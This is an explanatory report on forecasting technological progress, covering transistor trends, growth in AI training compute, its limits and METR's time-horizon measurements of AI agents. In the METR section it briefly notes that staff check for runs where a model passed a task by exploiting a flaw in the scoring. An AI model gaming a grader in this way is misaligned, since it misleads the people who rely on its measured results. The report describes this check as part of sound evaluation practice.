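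Clock speed rose a thousandfold between the Intel 8080 of 1974 and the Apple M2 of 2022, from 3 MHz to 3 GHz, according to a USC Viterbi article. (The article also gives the rise in transistor count as more than a factor of half a million, but its own figures imply a factor of about 4.4 million.) Almost all the gain in clock speed had come by 2002, when Intel's Pentium 4 ran at 3 GHz with 55 million transistors. The M2 has about 360 times as many transistors and runs at about the same speed.

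A forecaster in 2002 could have extended the trends in both clock speed and transistor counts. Clock speed had doubled every 2.8 years since 1974, and at that rate it would have passed 400 GHz by 2022. The transistor forecast would have been far more accurate, but anyone who used it to predict how fast ordinary programs would run would have guessed too high. After the clock speed trend broke, the programs that gained the most were those that could split their work into parts that run at the same time, as AI training does.

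### Density and cost in 2025 and 2026

HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts Rubin's two dies at around 800 mm² each, which is about as large as manufacturers can make them. The 4004 had about 190 transistors per square millimetre, and on these figures Rubin has 210 million. Of the 27 doublings in transistor count between the two processors, 20 came from higher density and 7 from larger area. Density alone doubled every 2.7 years.

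A single die can't get any larger, so the remaining ways to add transistors are higher density and more dies per package. HWCooling mentions unofficial reports that Nvidia cancelled a four-die version because of technical problems. Rubin has about 62% more transistors than Blackwell, the previous generation, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. Both have two dies at the size limit, so nearly all of this increase comes from density. If we date the two designs to 2024 and 2026, density is doubling about every 34 months.

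Apple's phone processors show a sharper slowdown. Their transistor density rose from about 10 million per square millimetre in 2013 to 83 million in 2018, doubling about every 20 months. By 2023 it had reached 183 million, doubling about every 53 months.

Cost per transistor, the quantity closest to Moore's original argument, is the price of a square millimetre of finished silicon divided by the transistor density. It fell between Blackwell and Rubin only if that price rose by less than 62%. Chip foundries keep their prices confidential, but outside estimates generally suggest that cost per transistor has fallen much more slowly since the early 2010s than before, if at all. This can't be seen in a chart of transistor counts, because a company can keep the count rising by selling larger and more expensive processors.

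### Tests on dozens of technologies

Moore's law is famous partly because it lasted, so its record alone would make extrapolation look more reliable than it is. For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, beer, solar panels and transistors. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula only to the data up to an earlier year and comparing its forecast with what happened next.

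They compared six formulas, including a general form of Moore's law in which the cost p of one unit falls exponentially with time:

p = p₀ × e^(−rt)

Its main rival was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936. Cost falls with x, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever produced:

p = c × x^(−w)

Wright's law is usually explained by people learning as they make things. It gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The results varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. A more complicated formula combining the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

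The two laws perform alike because production also tends to grow exponentially. If total production is x = x₀ × e^(gt), then t = ln(x/x₀)/g, and substituting this into Moore's formula gives Wright's, with w = r/g. For example, if cost falls at a rate of 0.1 a year and total production grows at 0.3, then w is one third, and each doubling of production cuts the cost by 21%. The laws give different forecasts only when production stops growing at its usual rate. If total production stopped growing, Wright's law would predict that costs stop falling, while Moore's law would predict that they keep falling at the same rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar error in the same direction. It is therefore hard to tell from past data whether time or effort drives the improvement.

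### How the error grows with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how wide the error bars on such a forecast should be. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average change per year and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. With an ordinary fitted line, the point after a bad year is expected to be back near the line, but in a random walk the shock permanently shifts the series, so the forecast starts from the latest value. The best estimate of μ is then the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, which is the two-point method from the start of this section.

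If the record contains m yearly changes and the forecast looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, which accumulate however well the forecaster knows the trend. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, which pushes the forecast further off every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back. The fraction in front corrects for estimating K and is close to 1 for long records.

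Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years ahead from only five yearly changes each. The errors grew with distance in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The reason appears to be that shocks in neighbouring years tend to point the same way. They therefore added a parameter θ, the share of one year's shock that carries over into the next, and found that 0.63 matched the errors well. The variance of the forecast then becomes

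K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

In Farmer and Lafond's data, the natural logarithm of the price of a transistor fell by 0.50 a year, with K = 0.24. The data cover 38 years, so m, the number of yearly changes, is 37. Over ten years, the logarithm should fall by 5, which means a price 148 times lower. Before the correction for θ, the variance is K²(τ + τ²/m) = 0.24² × (10 + 100/37) = 0.73. The correction raises it to 1.32, so the standard deviation is 1.15. A 95% range extends about two standard deviations, or 2.3, on either side of the forecast logarithm. Since e^2.3 is about 10, the range for the price runs from a tenth of the forecast to ten times the forecast.

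| Years ahead | Forecast fall in price | 95% range, simple formula | 95% range, with θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.6 times either way | 1.6 times either way |
| 5 | 12-fold | 3.1 times | 4.5 times |
| 10 | 148-fold | 5.5 times | 10 times |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 14 times | 37 times |

Uncertainty of a factor of ten still leaves a useful forecast, because at this rate of improvement it corresponds to less than five years of progress. Even at the pessimistic end of the range, transistors are about 15 times cheaper after ten years. For technologies that improve more slowly, the same method can leave it unclear whether prices will rise or fall. The price of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year, with K = 0.15. From 2013 to 2030, the logarithm of the price should fall by 1.7, with a standard deviation of 1.03, so there is a chance of about 5% that panels will cost more in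 2030 than in 2013.

These ranges include the effect of past changes in trend, because the 53 technologies had some. They may still be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster in an early year could not have known which ones to remove. There was also some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond about eleven years.

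The formula gives much larger errors for short records. With five yearly changes instead of 37 and the same K, the simple version gives a squared error four and a half times as large at ten years, so the typical error in the logarithm is about twice as large. Many AI capability series cover little more than five years.

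## Extending the trend in computing power

For his 1975 forecast, Moore separated the sources of growth in components per chip and asked how much longer each could last. The same method works for the compute that companies put into AI models, because we can count chips, money and training time. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider compute trends useful for forecasting because these trends follow from the economics of hardware. They also warn that the influential forecasting models in this field lack independent validation.

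### Splitting the growth of training compute

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. For one training run it is

C = n × s × u × t

where n is the number of chips, s is the peak speed of each chip, u is the share of that speed the run achieves and t is the length of the run. Since the factors multiply, so do their yearly growth rates.

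Epoch AI fitted an exponential to each factor, using models since 2018 that were among the ten largest of their time.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | about 27% |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17-fold | 3.74 to 4.62 | |

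A factor's share is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the sum of the three logarithms. The three rates multiply to only 3.6 because many models lack a figure for at least one factor. Epoch AI left out u, which it could estimate for only 22 models and which rose by about 10% a year.

Growth can also be split into spending and compute per dollar. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that investment in AI hardware has grown 2.5-fold a year and compute per dollar 1.5-fold, which together give 3.75-fold. This agrees fairly well with the other split, in which chip-hours (the number of chips times the length of the run) grew 2.6-fold a year (1.69 × 1.53). If an hour on a current chip costs about the same in each generation, spending grows at that rate too, whether the extra hours come from more chips or longer runs.

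Only the speed of each chip resembles Moore's law. It grew 1.41-fold a year, which happens to match a doubling every two years. About three quarters of the growth in training compute came from companies using more chips and running them for longer. That part of the growth depends on budgets and schedules, so the long record of Moore's law is little evidence of how long that part will continue.

The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its records is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model was released in July 2025, and larger runs have probably taken place since, as companies have disclosed little about their newest models. If training compute keeps growing 4.17-fold a year from Grok 4's level, a run 400 times larger than Grok 4's, or 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would follow in the autumn of 2029. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth would fall to about 2.7-fold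 a year and that run would come in mid-2031.

### Why training runs will stop getting longer

There is a good economic reason to expect this change. A developer who starts a run later can use better chips and better algorithms. Suppose that a model has to be ready by a fixed date, that the run takes L years and that it uses the technology available when it starts. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of the run is proportional to

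L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar and algorithms become three times as efficient. So g is the natural logarithm of 1.35 × 3, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same figure, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Since 2020, the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year. At that pace, it would reach the limit in about May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. Developers could make up for the lost growth by adding chips faster, but this would cost more.

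### Current growth rates

Training runs are only one use of AI chips, and other measures of computing capacity are growing at different rates.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, by Moore's law | 1.4-fold | 24 months |
| New AI computing capacity per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Total AI computing capacity, latest year | 2.6-fold | 9 months |
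| Compute of the largest training runs, since 2018 | 4.2-fold | 6 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6-fold | 5 months |

The sixfold growth of 2023 came from a rush to buy Nvidia's H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

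Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives the figures for total capacity and for agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps). The two sets of figures differ because newer chips run agents better than their arithmetic speed suggests. A forecast of how many agents companies could run should use the agent series rather than the count of chips, because the two differ by a factor of 1.8 after one year.

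The leading developers are also growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute rises fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two companies together used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share was 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, their share rises by a third each year, reaching 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, they can hardly grow faster than the world's supply of chips.

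A forecaster who extends the trend for leading developers past that point assumes the whole industry will speed up. That assumption is easy to miss in a chart that shows only those developers.

### Power, chips and data

Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether scaling could continue to 2030 examined four physical limits and estimated the largest training run each would allow by then.

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
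|---|---|
| Electric power, spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in processing and communication | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Taking all four constraints together, the study concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size that fourfold annual growth was heading toward, would probably be feasible. It projected that power would limit training runs first, followed by chips. Delays matter because a model has to process many batches of data one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time to pass through the model's layers.

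The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 chips drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But the estimate assumes that chips will become four times more energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic will halve the power needed, and runs will last three times as long. Together, these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

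OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The 2024 study's central path implied about 9.5 gigawatts for all American AI data centres at that date, so the two companies alone could exceed it, though some of their capacity may be abroad. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power has so far been less of an obstacle than the study suggested it might be, but a single 6-gigawatt training run would still need as much power as outside forecasters expect either company to have in total at the end of 2026. OpenAI itself forecasts capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts for 2027.

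The number of chips has also grown quickly. The study calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 chips or their equivalent. If one developer could get a fifth of the supply, the world would need about 100 million. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.6-fold a year, it would pass 100 million in the second half of 2027.

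That calculation assumes that memory makers can keep up. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs for AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the broader category that includes HBM, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%. Revenue per unit shipped therefore rose about 4.5-fold. The study noted that much of the early growth in HBM came from diverting production from ordinary memory. Manufacturers can keep doing this only while enough ordinary production remains to divert.

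Forecasts disagree on how long the memory shortage will last. Micron has already committed most of its supply for next year (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). SK Hynix expects 2027 to be the worst year and the shortage to last until 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Both companies sell memory and benefit if customers expect scarcity, and SK Hynix made its forecast on the day its shares began trading on Nasdaq. The consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow considerably in 2027 and thinks the market could fall in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also warns that overcapacity could follow. Until supply catches up, high memory prices reduce the compute that a given budget can buy.

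Data is the most uncertain of the four limits. A common rule for training language models is to use 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a run on D tokens takes 6 × D/20 × D, or 0.3D², FLOP. The study estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens, more than the study projected the web would hold in 2030.

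Developers can add images and video, or have models generate data. The study found synthetic data promising in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but its value in other fields was less certain. Genewein and colleagues think models may get past a data shortage relatively smoothly by training on data from their own interactions with simulations and the real world. If they are right, a shortage would increase the demand for compute, which is needed to generate that data.

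### Who pays for it

The 2024 study estimated that the computing cluster for its 2030 run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and left open whether anyone would pay for it. That estimate still looks reasonable, since Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, or about $230 billion for 6 gigawatts.

Spending has kept pace with the trend so far, but it is growing faster than the income that supports it. Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the combined capital spending and operating cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending grew about 70% a year, while operating cash flow grew about 23%. Epoch AI found that if both trends continued, spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The companies can spend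 beyond that point by borrowing, selling shares or using their savings. All five are still profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over several years.

Lenders have been willing to fund the growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in yearly revenue when it announced the plan. Investors lent $34.5 billion for the chips. Broadcom, which helps make them, agreed to cover most of any losses on $30 billion of that debt. The other $4.5 billion had no such backing and paid 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest part that Broadcom backed. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. But the arrangement relies on suppliers taking on much of the risk that their customer can't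 pay, so a fall in confidence could affect lenders, suppliers and developers together.

Over a longer period, analysts' spending forecasts fall far below continued exponential growth. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the spending of the largest cloud companies at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Analysts expect it to reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stay near that level until 2030. Growth of 70% a year from 2026 would take it to $6.5 trillion in 2030, more than five times the analysts' figure and about 6% of the world's present output.

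If spending levels off while chips improve 1.35-fold a year, the capacity added each year will double only about every 28 months, slightly slower than Moore's law. Total capacity will keep growing because companies will still be adding chips. Unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth, such a slowdown is hard to avoid at some point. For a forecast to 2030, the growth of spending deserves more attention than any of the physical limits.

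### What additional compute buys

A scaling law relates a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of data it learns from. A common form is

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. E is the part of the error that no model can remove, since nobody can predict every next word of a text. The remaining terms shrink as the model and its data grow.

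The 2024 study used a version called the Chinchilla scaling law, under which a developer with more compute should increase parameters and data in the same proportion. With ten times the compute, each increases by a factor of about 3.2. The removable error is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of parameters, and therefore to the sixth root of compute. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the removable error by 10^(−1/6), or about 0.68.

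The following example uses invented starting values of 1.7 for the irreducible error and 0.4 for the removable error. The error is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The last column converts the error back into a typical probability.

| Compute | Removable error | Total error | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
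| 1 | 0.40 | 2.10 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 1.97 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.19 | 1.89 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 1.83 | 16% |

Each tenfold increase in computing power dependably removes about a third of what is left, so the total falls by 6%, then 4%, then 3%.

The argument that exponential inputs produce only linear progress assumes that a capability score rises by a fixed number of points, b, each time compute grows tenfold. If compute grows by a constant factor g each year, the score rises by a constant b × log₁₀ g points a year. At 4.17-fold growth, that is 0.62b points a year. If growth fell to 1.35-fold, it would be 0.13b, about a fifth as much. On this view, progress is steady while budgets grow and becomes much slower when they level off, but it doesn't stop.

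The argument depends on what the score measures. A small fall in error can make a model useful for something it could not do before, especially in tasks with many steps. A model that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing a 69-step task and a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task. If ten times as much compute reduces the mistake rate by the same proportion as the removable error, to 0.68%, the model has an even chance of completing a 101-step task. A firm that needs the 100-step task completed at least half the time could use the second model but not the first.

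The history of OpenAI's models fits this reply. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 was about 10,000 times the scale of GPT-2, and that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would exceed GPT-4 by about the same factor. By the sixth-root rule, a 10,000-fold increase reduces the removable error to about a fifth of its previous value. The increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4, along with better algorithms and further training, took the models from rudimentary text to sophisticated problem-solving.

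Genewein and colleagues conclude that exponential growth in compute may give linear growth in capability, exponential growth or anything in between. They add that simple scaling laws have predicted well over a limited range but sometimes break down. Forecasters can use a scaling law to forecast a model's prediction error, but not which tasks the model will be able to do at that level of error.

### Better algorithms

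Developers also get more from the same compute by improving their algorithms. Researchers measure this by how much compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, has fallen about threefold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite a newer estimate of about sixfold a year for modern models. They attribute most of the gains to many small improvements rather than to breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

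Forecasters often combine these gains with physical compute and call the result "effective compute". Genewein and colleagues multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, then round the result from 11.25 down to tenfold a year. The figure for algorithms is the least certain of the three. With Epoch AI's range of twofold to sixfold for algorithms, effective compute would grow between 7.5-fold and 22.5-fold a year. After five years, the high estimate would be 243 times the low one.

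Some of the uncertainty comes from what people count as an algorithmic gain. A forum post, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, disputes an estimate that software for using hardware more efficiently had brought gains of up to twentyfold. It points out that the share of peak speed that large training runs achieve had varied by less than a factor of two in six years. Epoch AI found that this share grew about 10% a year in its small sample, which is consistent with the post because it compounds to a factor of 1.8 over six years. Some techniques speed up only one part of the calculation, so multiplying their separate gains exaggerates the total. Others help only when a finished model is in use.

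Prices fall because of competition as well as gains in efficiency, so a price series overstates how fast algorithms are improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to run a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. In recent years, the prices developers charge for a fixed level of performance have fallen fivefold to tenfold a year by one estimate and thirteenfold by another. Epoch AI gives a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

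Even with generous assumptions about algorithms, the scaling law predicts slower growth in capability than has been measured. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the example of the 69-step task implies that the length of tasks models can complete grows about 1.5-fold a year, but METR's time horizon has grown about 3.6-fold a year. Either mistakes on such tasks fall much faster than prediction error does, or much of the improvement comes from methods that the scaling law leaves out, such as training models directly on the tasks. Forecasting the time horizon therefore requires examining the time-horizon data directly.

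## Measuring and extending a trend in model capability

METR's 50% time horizon expresses a model's capability as an amount of human working time, in minutes or hours, so forecasters can plot it and extend the trend as they would for transistor counts. Unlike a transistor count, it is a statistical estimate that shifts when METR changes its tasks, its human timings or the curve it fits. The main alternative, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many tests into one score and has different problems.

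### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives two reasons for measuring AI ability by task length. AI agents often have the skills for each step of a task but struggle to string many steps together. The time human experts needed for a task also strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result as a pass or a fail.

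METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years' experience, to attempt the tasks, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate.

A model then attempts each task, usually six or eight times. It works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and lets it proceed in steps. METR's staff check for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The calculation does not include the time the model takes, which is typically several times shorter than a person's on tasks it completes.

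Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If t is the length of a task, the model's predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR fits the curve by choosing the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts.

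Solving the same equation for t gives the horizon at any other level of reliability:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% reliability, 1/p − 1 is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), and β determines how much shorter it is than the 50% horizon, h. In a March 2026 research note for METR on the method's assumptions, Alexander Barry gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 0.6, which gives the following curve.

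| Length of task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The curve is shallow, so requiring modestly higher reliability greatly shortens the horizon. At 99% reliability, the formula gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

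A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length tends to succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Retrying after a failure therefore helps less than the 50% figure suggests.

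### The series from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

| Release | Model | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | about 2 seconds | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | about 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| April 2025 | o3 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
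| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The figure for GPT-2 comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) and is based on METR's original set of 170 tasks. The rows from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 show METR's January 2026 estimates. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made the newest models' curves too shallow and their horizons too long. The correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes it but the January estimates do not, so the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is probably somewhat larger than the table suggests.

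GPT-5's entry also differs from the 2 hours 17 minutes used in Schrittwieser's forecast. METR raised its estimate by 55% when it moved from 170 tasks to 228, although the model had not changed. At one doubling every seven months, that increase equals more than four months of progress.

The last row shows that the series is running out of tasks long enough to measure new models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, none takes more than 30 hours, and METR has human timings for just five of those 31. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the data barely constrain the right-hand side of its curve. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

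### Fitting the doubling time

To find the trend, METR takes the models that set a record when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons, as we did for transistors. The results depend on the first year included and the set of tasks.

| Tasks | Models since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 170 | 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Original 170 | 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
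| Original 170 | 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| 228, January 2026 | 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 228, January 2026 | 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 228, January 2026 | 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR describes the figure for the whole period as seven months, although 196 days is closer to six and a half months. The January fit uses the original results for its three earliest models, because METR did not test them on the new tasks.

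As of early 2026, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 was a little over four months, down from the original 165 days. Most of the difference came from changes to the tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 then fell by 35% and 57%, while those for the newest models rose, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that this naturally happens when tasks are added without a rigid rule for choosing them.

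The choice of starting year has a larger effect. Calculated from only the first and last points of each period, the doubling time for horizons was about 7.3 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and about 4.5 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. The 196-day figure averages over the slower and faster periods, so extending it from 2026 means forecasting a return to nearly the old pace. The 89-day figure is based on two years of data and a handful of models.

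Earlier estimates of the recent pace show how unstable such short fits are. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Five months later, METR's fit for the two years together gave 89 days. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's original hint of a faster pace from 2024 rested on only six data points.

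On 20 November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), using a new suite (TH2) that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the main results as reported by the news site The Information. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same models still fall short of people on work that needs judgment.

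A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the two recent figures from January. It suggests that the faster pace has lasted through most of 2026, after the old tasks had stopped giving reliable measurements. In February, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was 1.7 doublings short of 40 hours. A forecast made then would put the 40-hour horizon in February 2027 if each doubling took seven months, or in August 2026 if each took 3.6. By November METR was already reporting a horizon of a working week, which favours the faster rate, although the change of tasks prevents an exact comparison.

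### One extrapolation at two speeds

Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026. A horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) is then 2.1 doublings away, and a horizon of one working year (about 2,000 hours) is 5.6 doublings away.

| 50% time horizon | Doublings needed | Date at 7 months | Date at 3.6 months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | early 2028 | summer 2027 | 7 months |
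| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | March 2030 | July 2028 | 19 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | February 2032 | July 2029 | 31 months |

The gap between the dates grows by 3.4 months with every doubling needed to reach the target. The gap between the horizons on any given date grows much faster. By November 2029, seven-month doublings multiply the horizon by 35, to about 1,400 hours or eight and a half working months, while 3.6-month doublings multiply it by more than 1,000, to about 20 working years. Using METR's unrounded doubling time of 196.5 days instead of seven months raises the multiple of 35 to the 48 calculated earlier.

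An error in the starting value matters less. If GPT-6 Astra's true horizon were 20 hours, every date in the table would move back by one doubling time, which is 3.6 or 7 months. That shift matters about as much as the choice between the two speeds for the one-month target, but far less for the ten-year target.

The lower rows also stretch the meaning of the measure. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can split it into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR would probably struggle to find enough tasks of this kind that take a person ten years, or to time anyone doing them, so testing may never be able to confirm the date the formula gives for a 20,000-hour horizon.

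### Uncertain levels and the curve's shape

Barry's note deals mainly with the level of the horizon, particularly for Claude Opus 4.6, which was then the model closest to the limit of the tasks. In one experiment, he altered the model's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon from the fitted curve fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

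The cause is the assumed shape of the curve. A steep logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, but real models occasionally fail those. A few such failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which moves the 50% point right and the 80% point left. Barry tried about ten other ways of drawing the curve, which for Opus 4.6 lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave every model the same slope.

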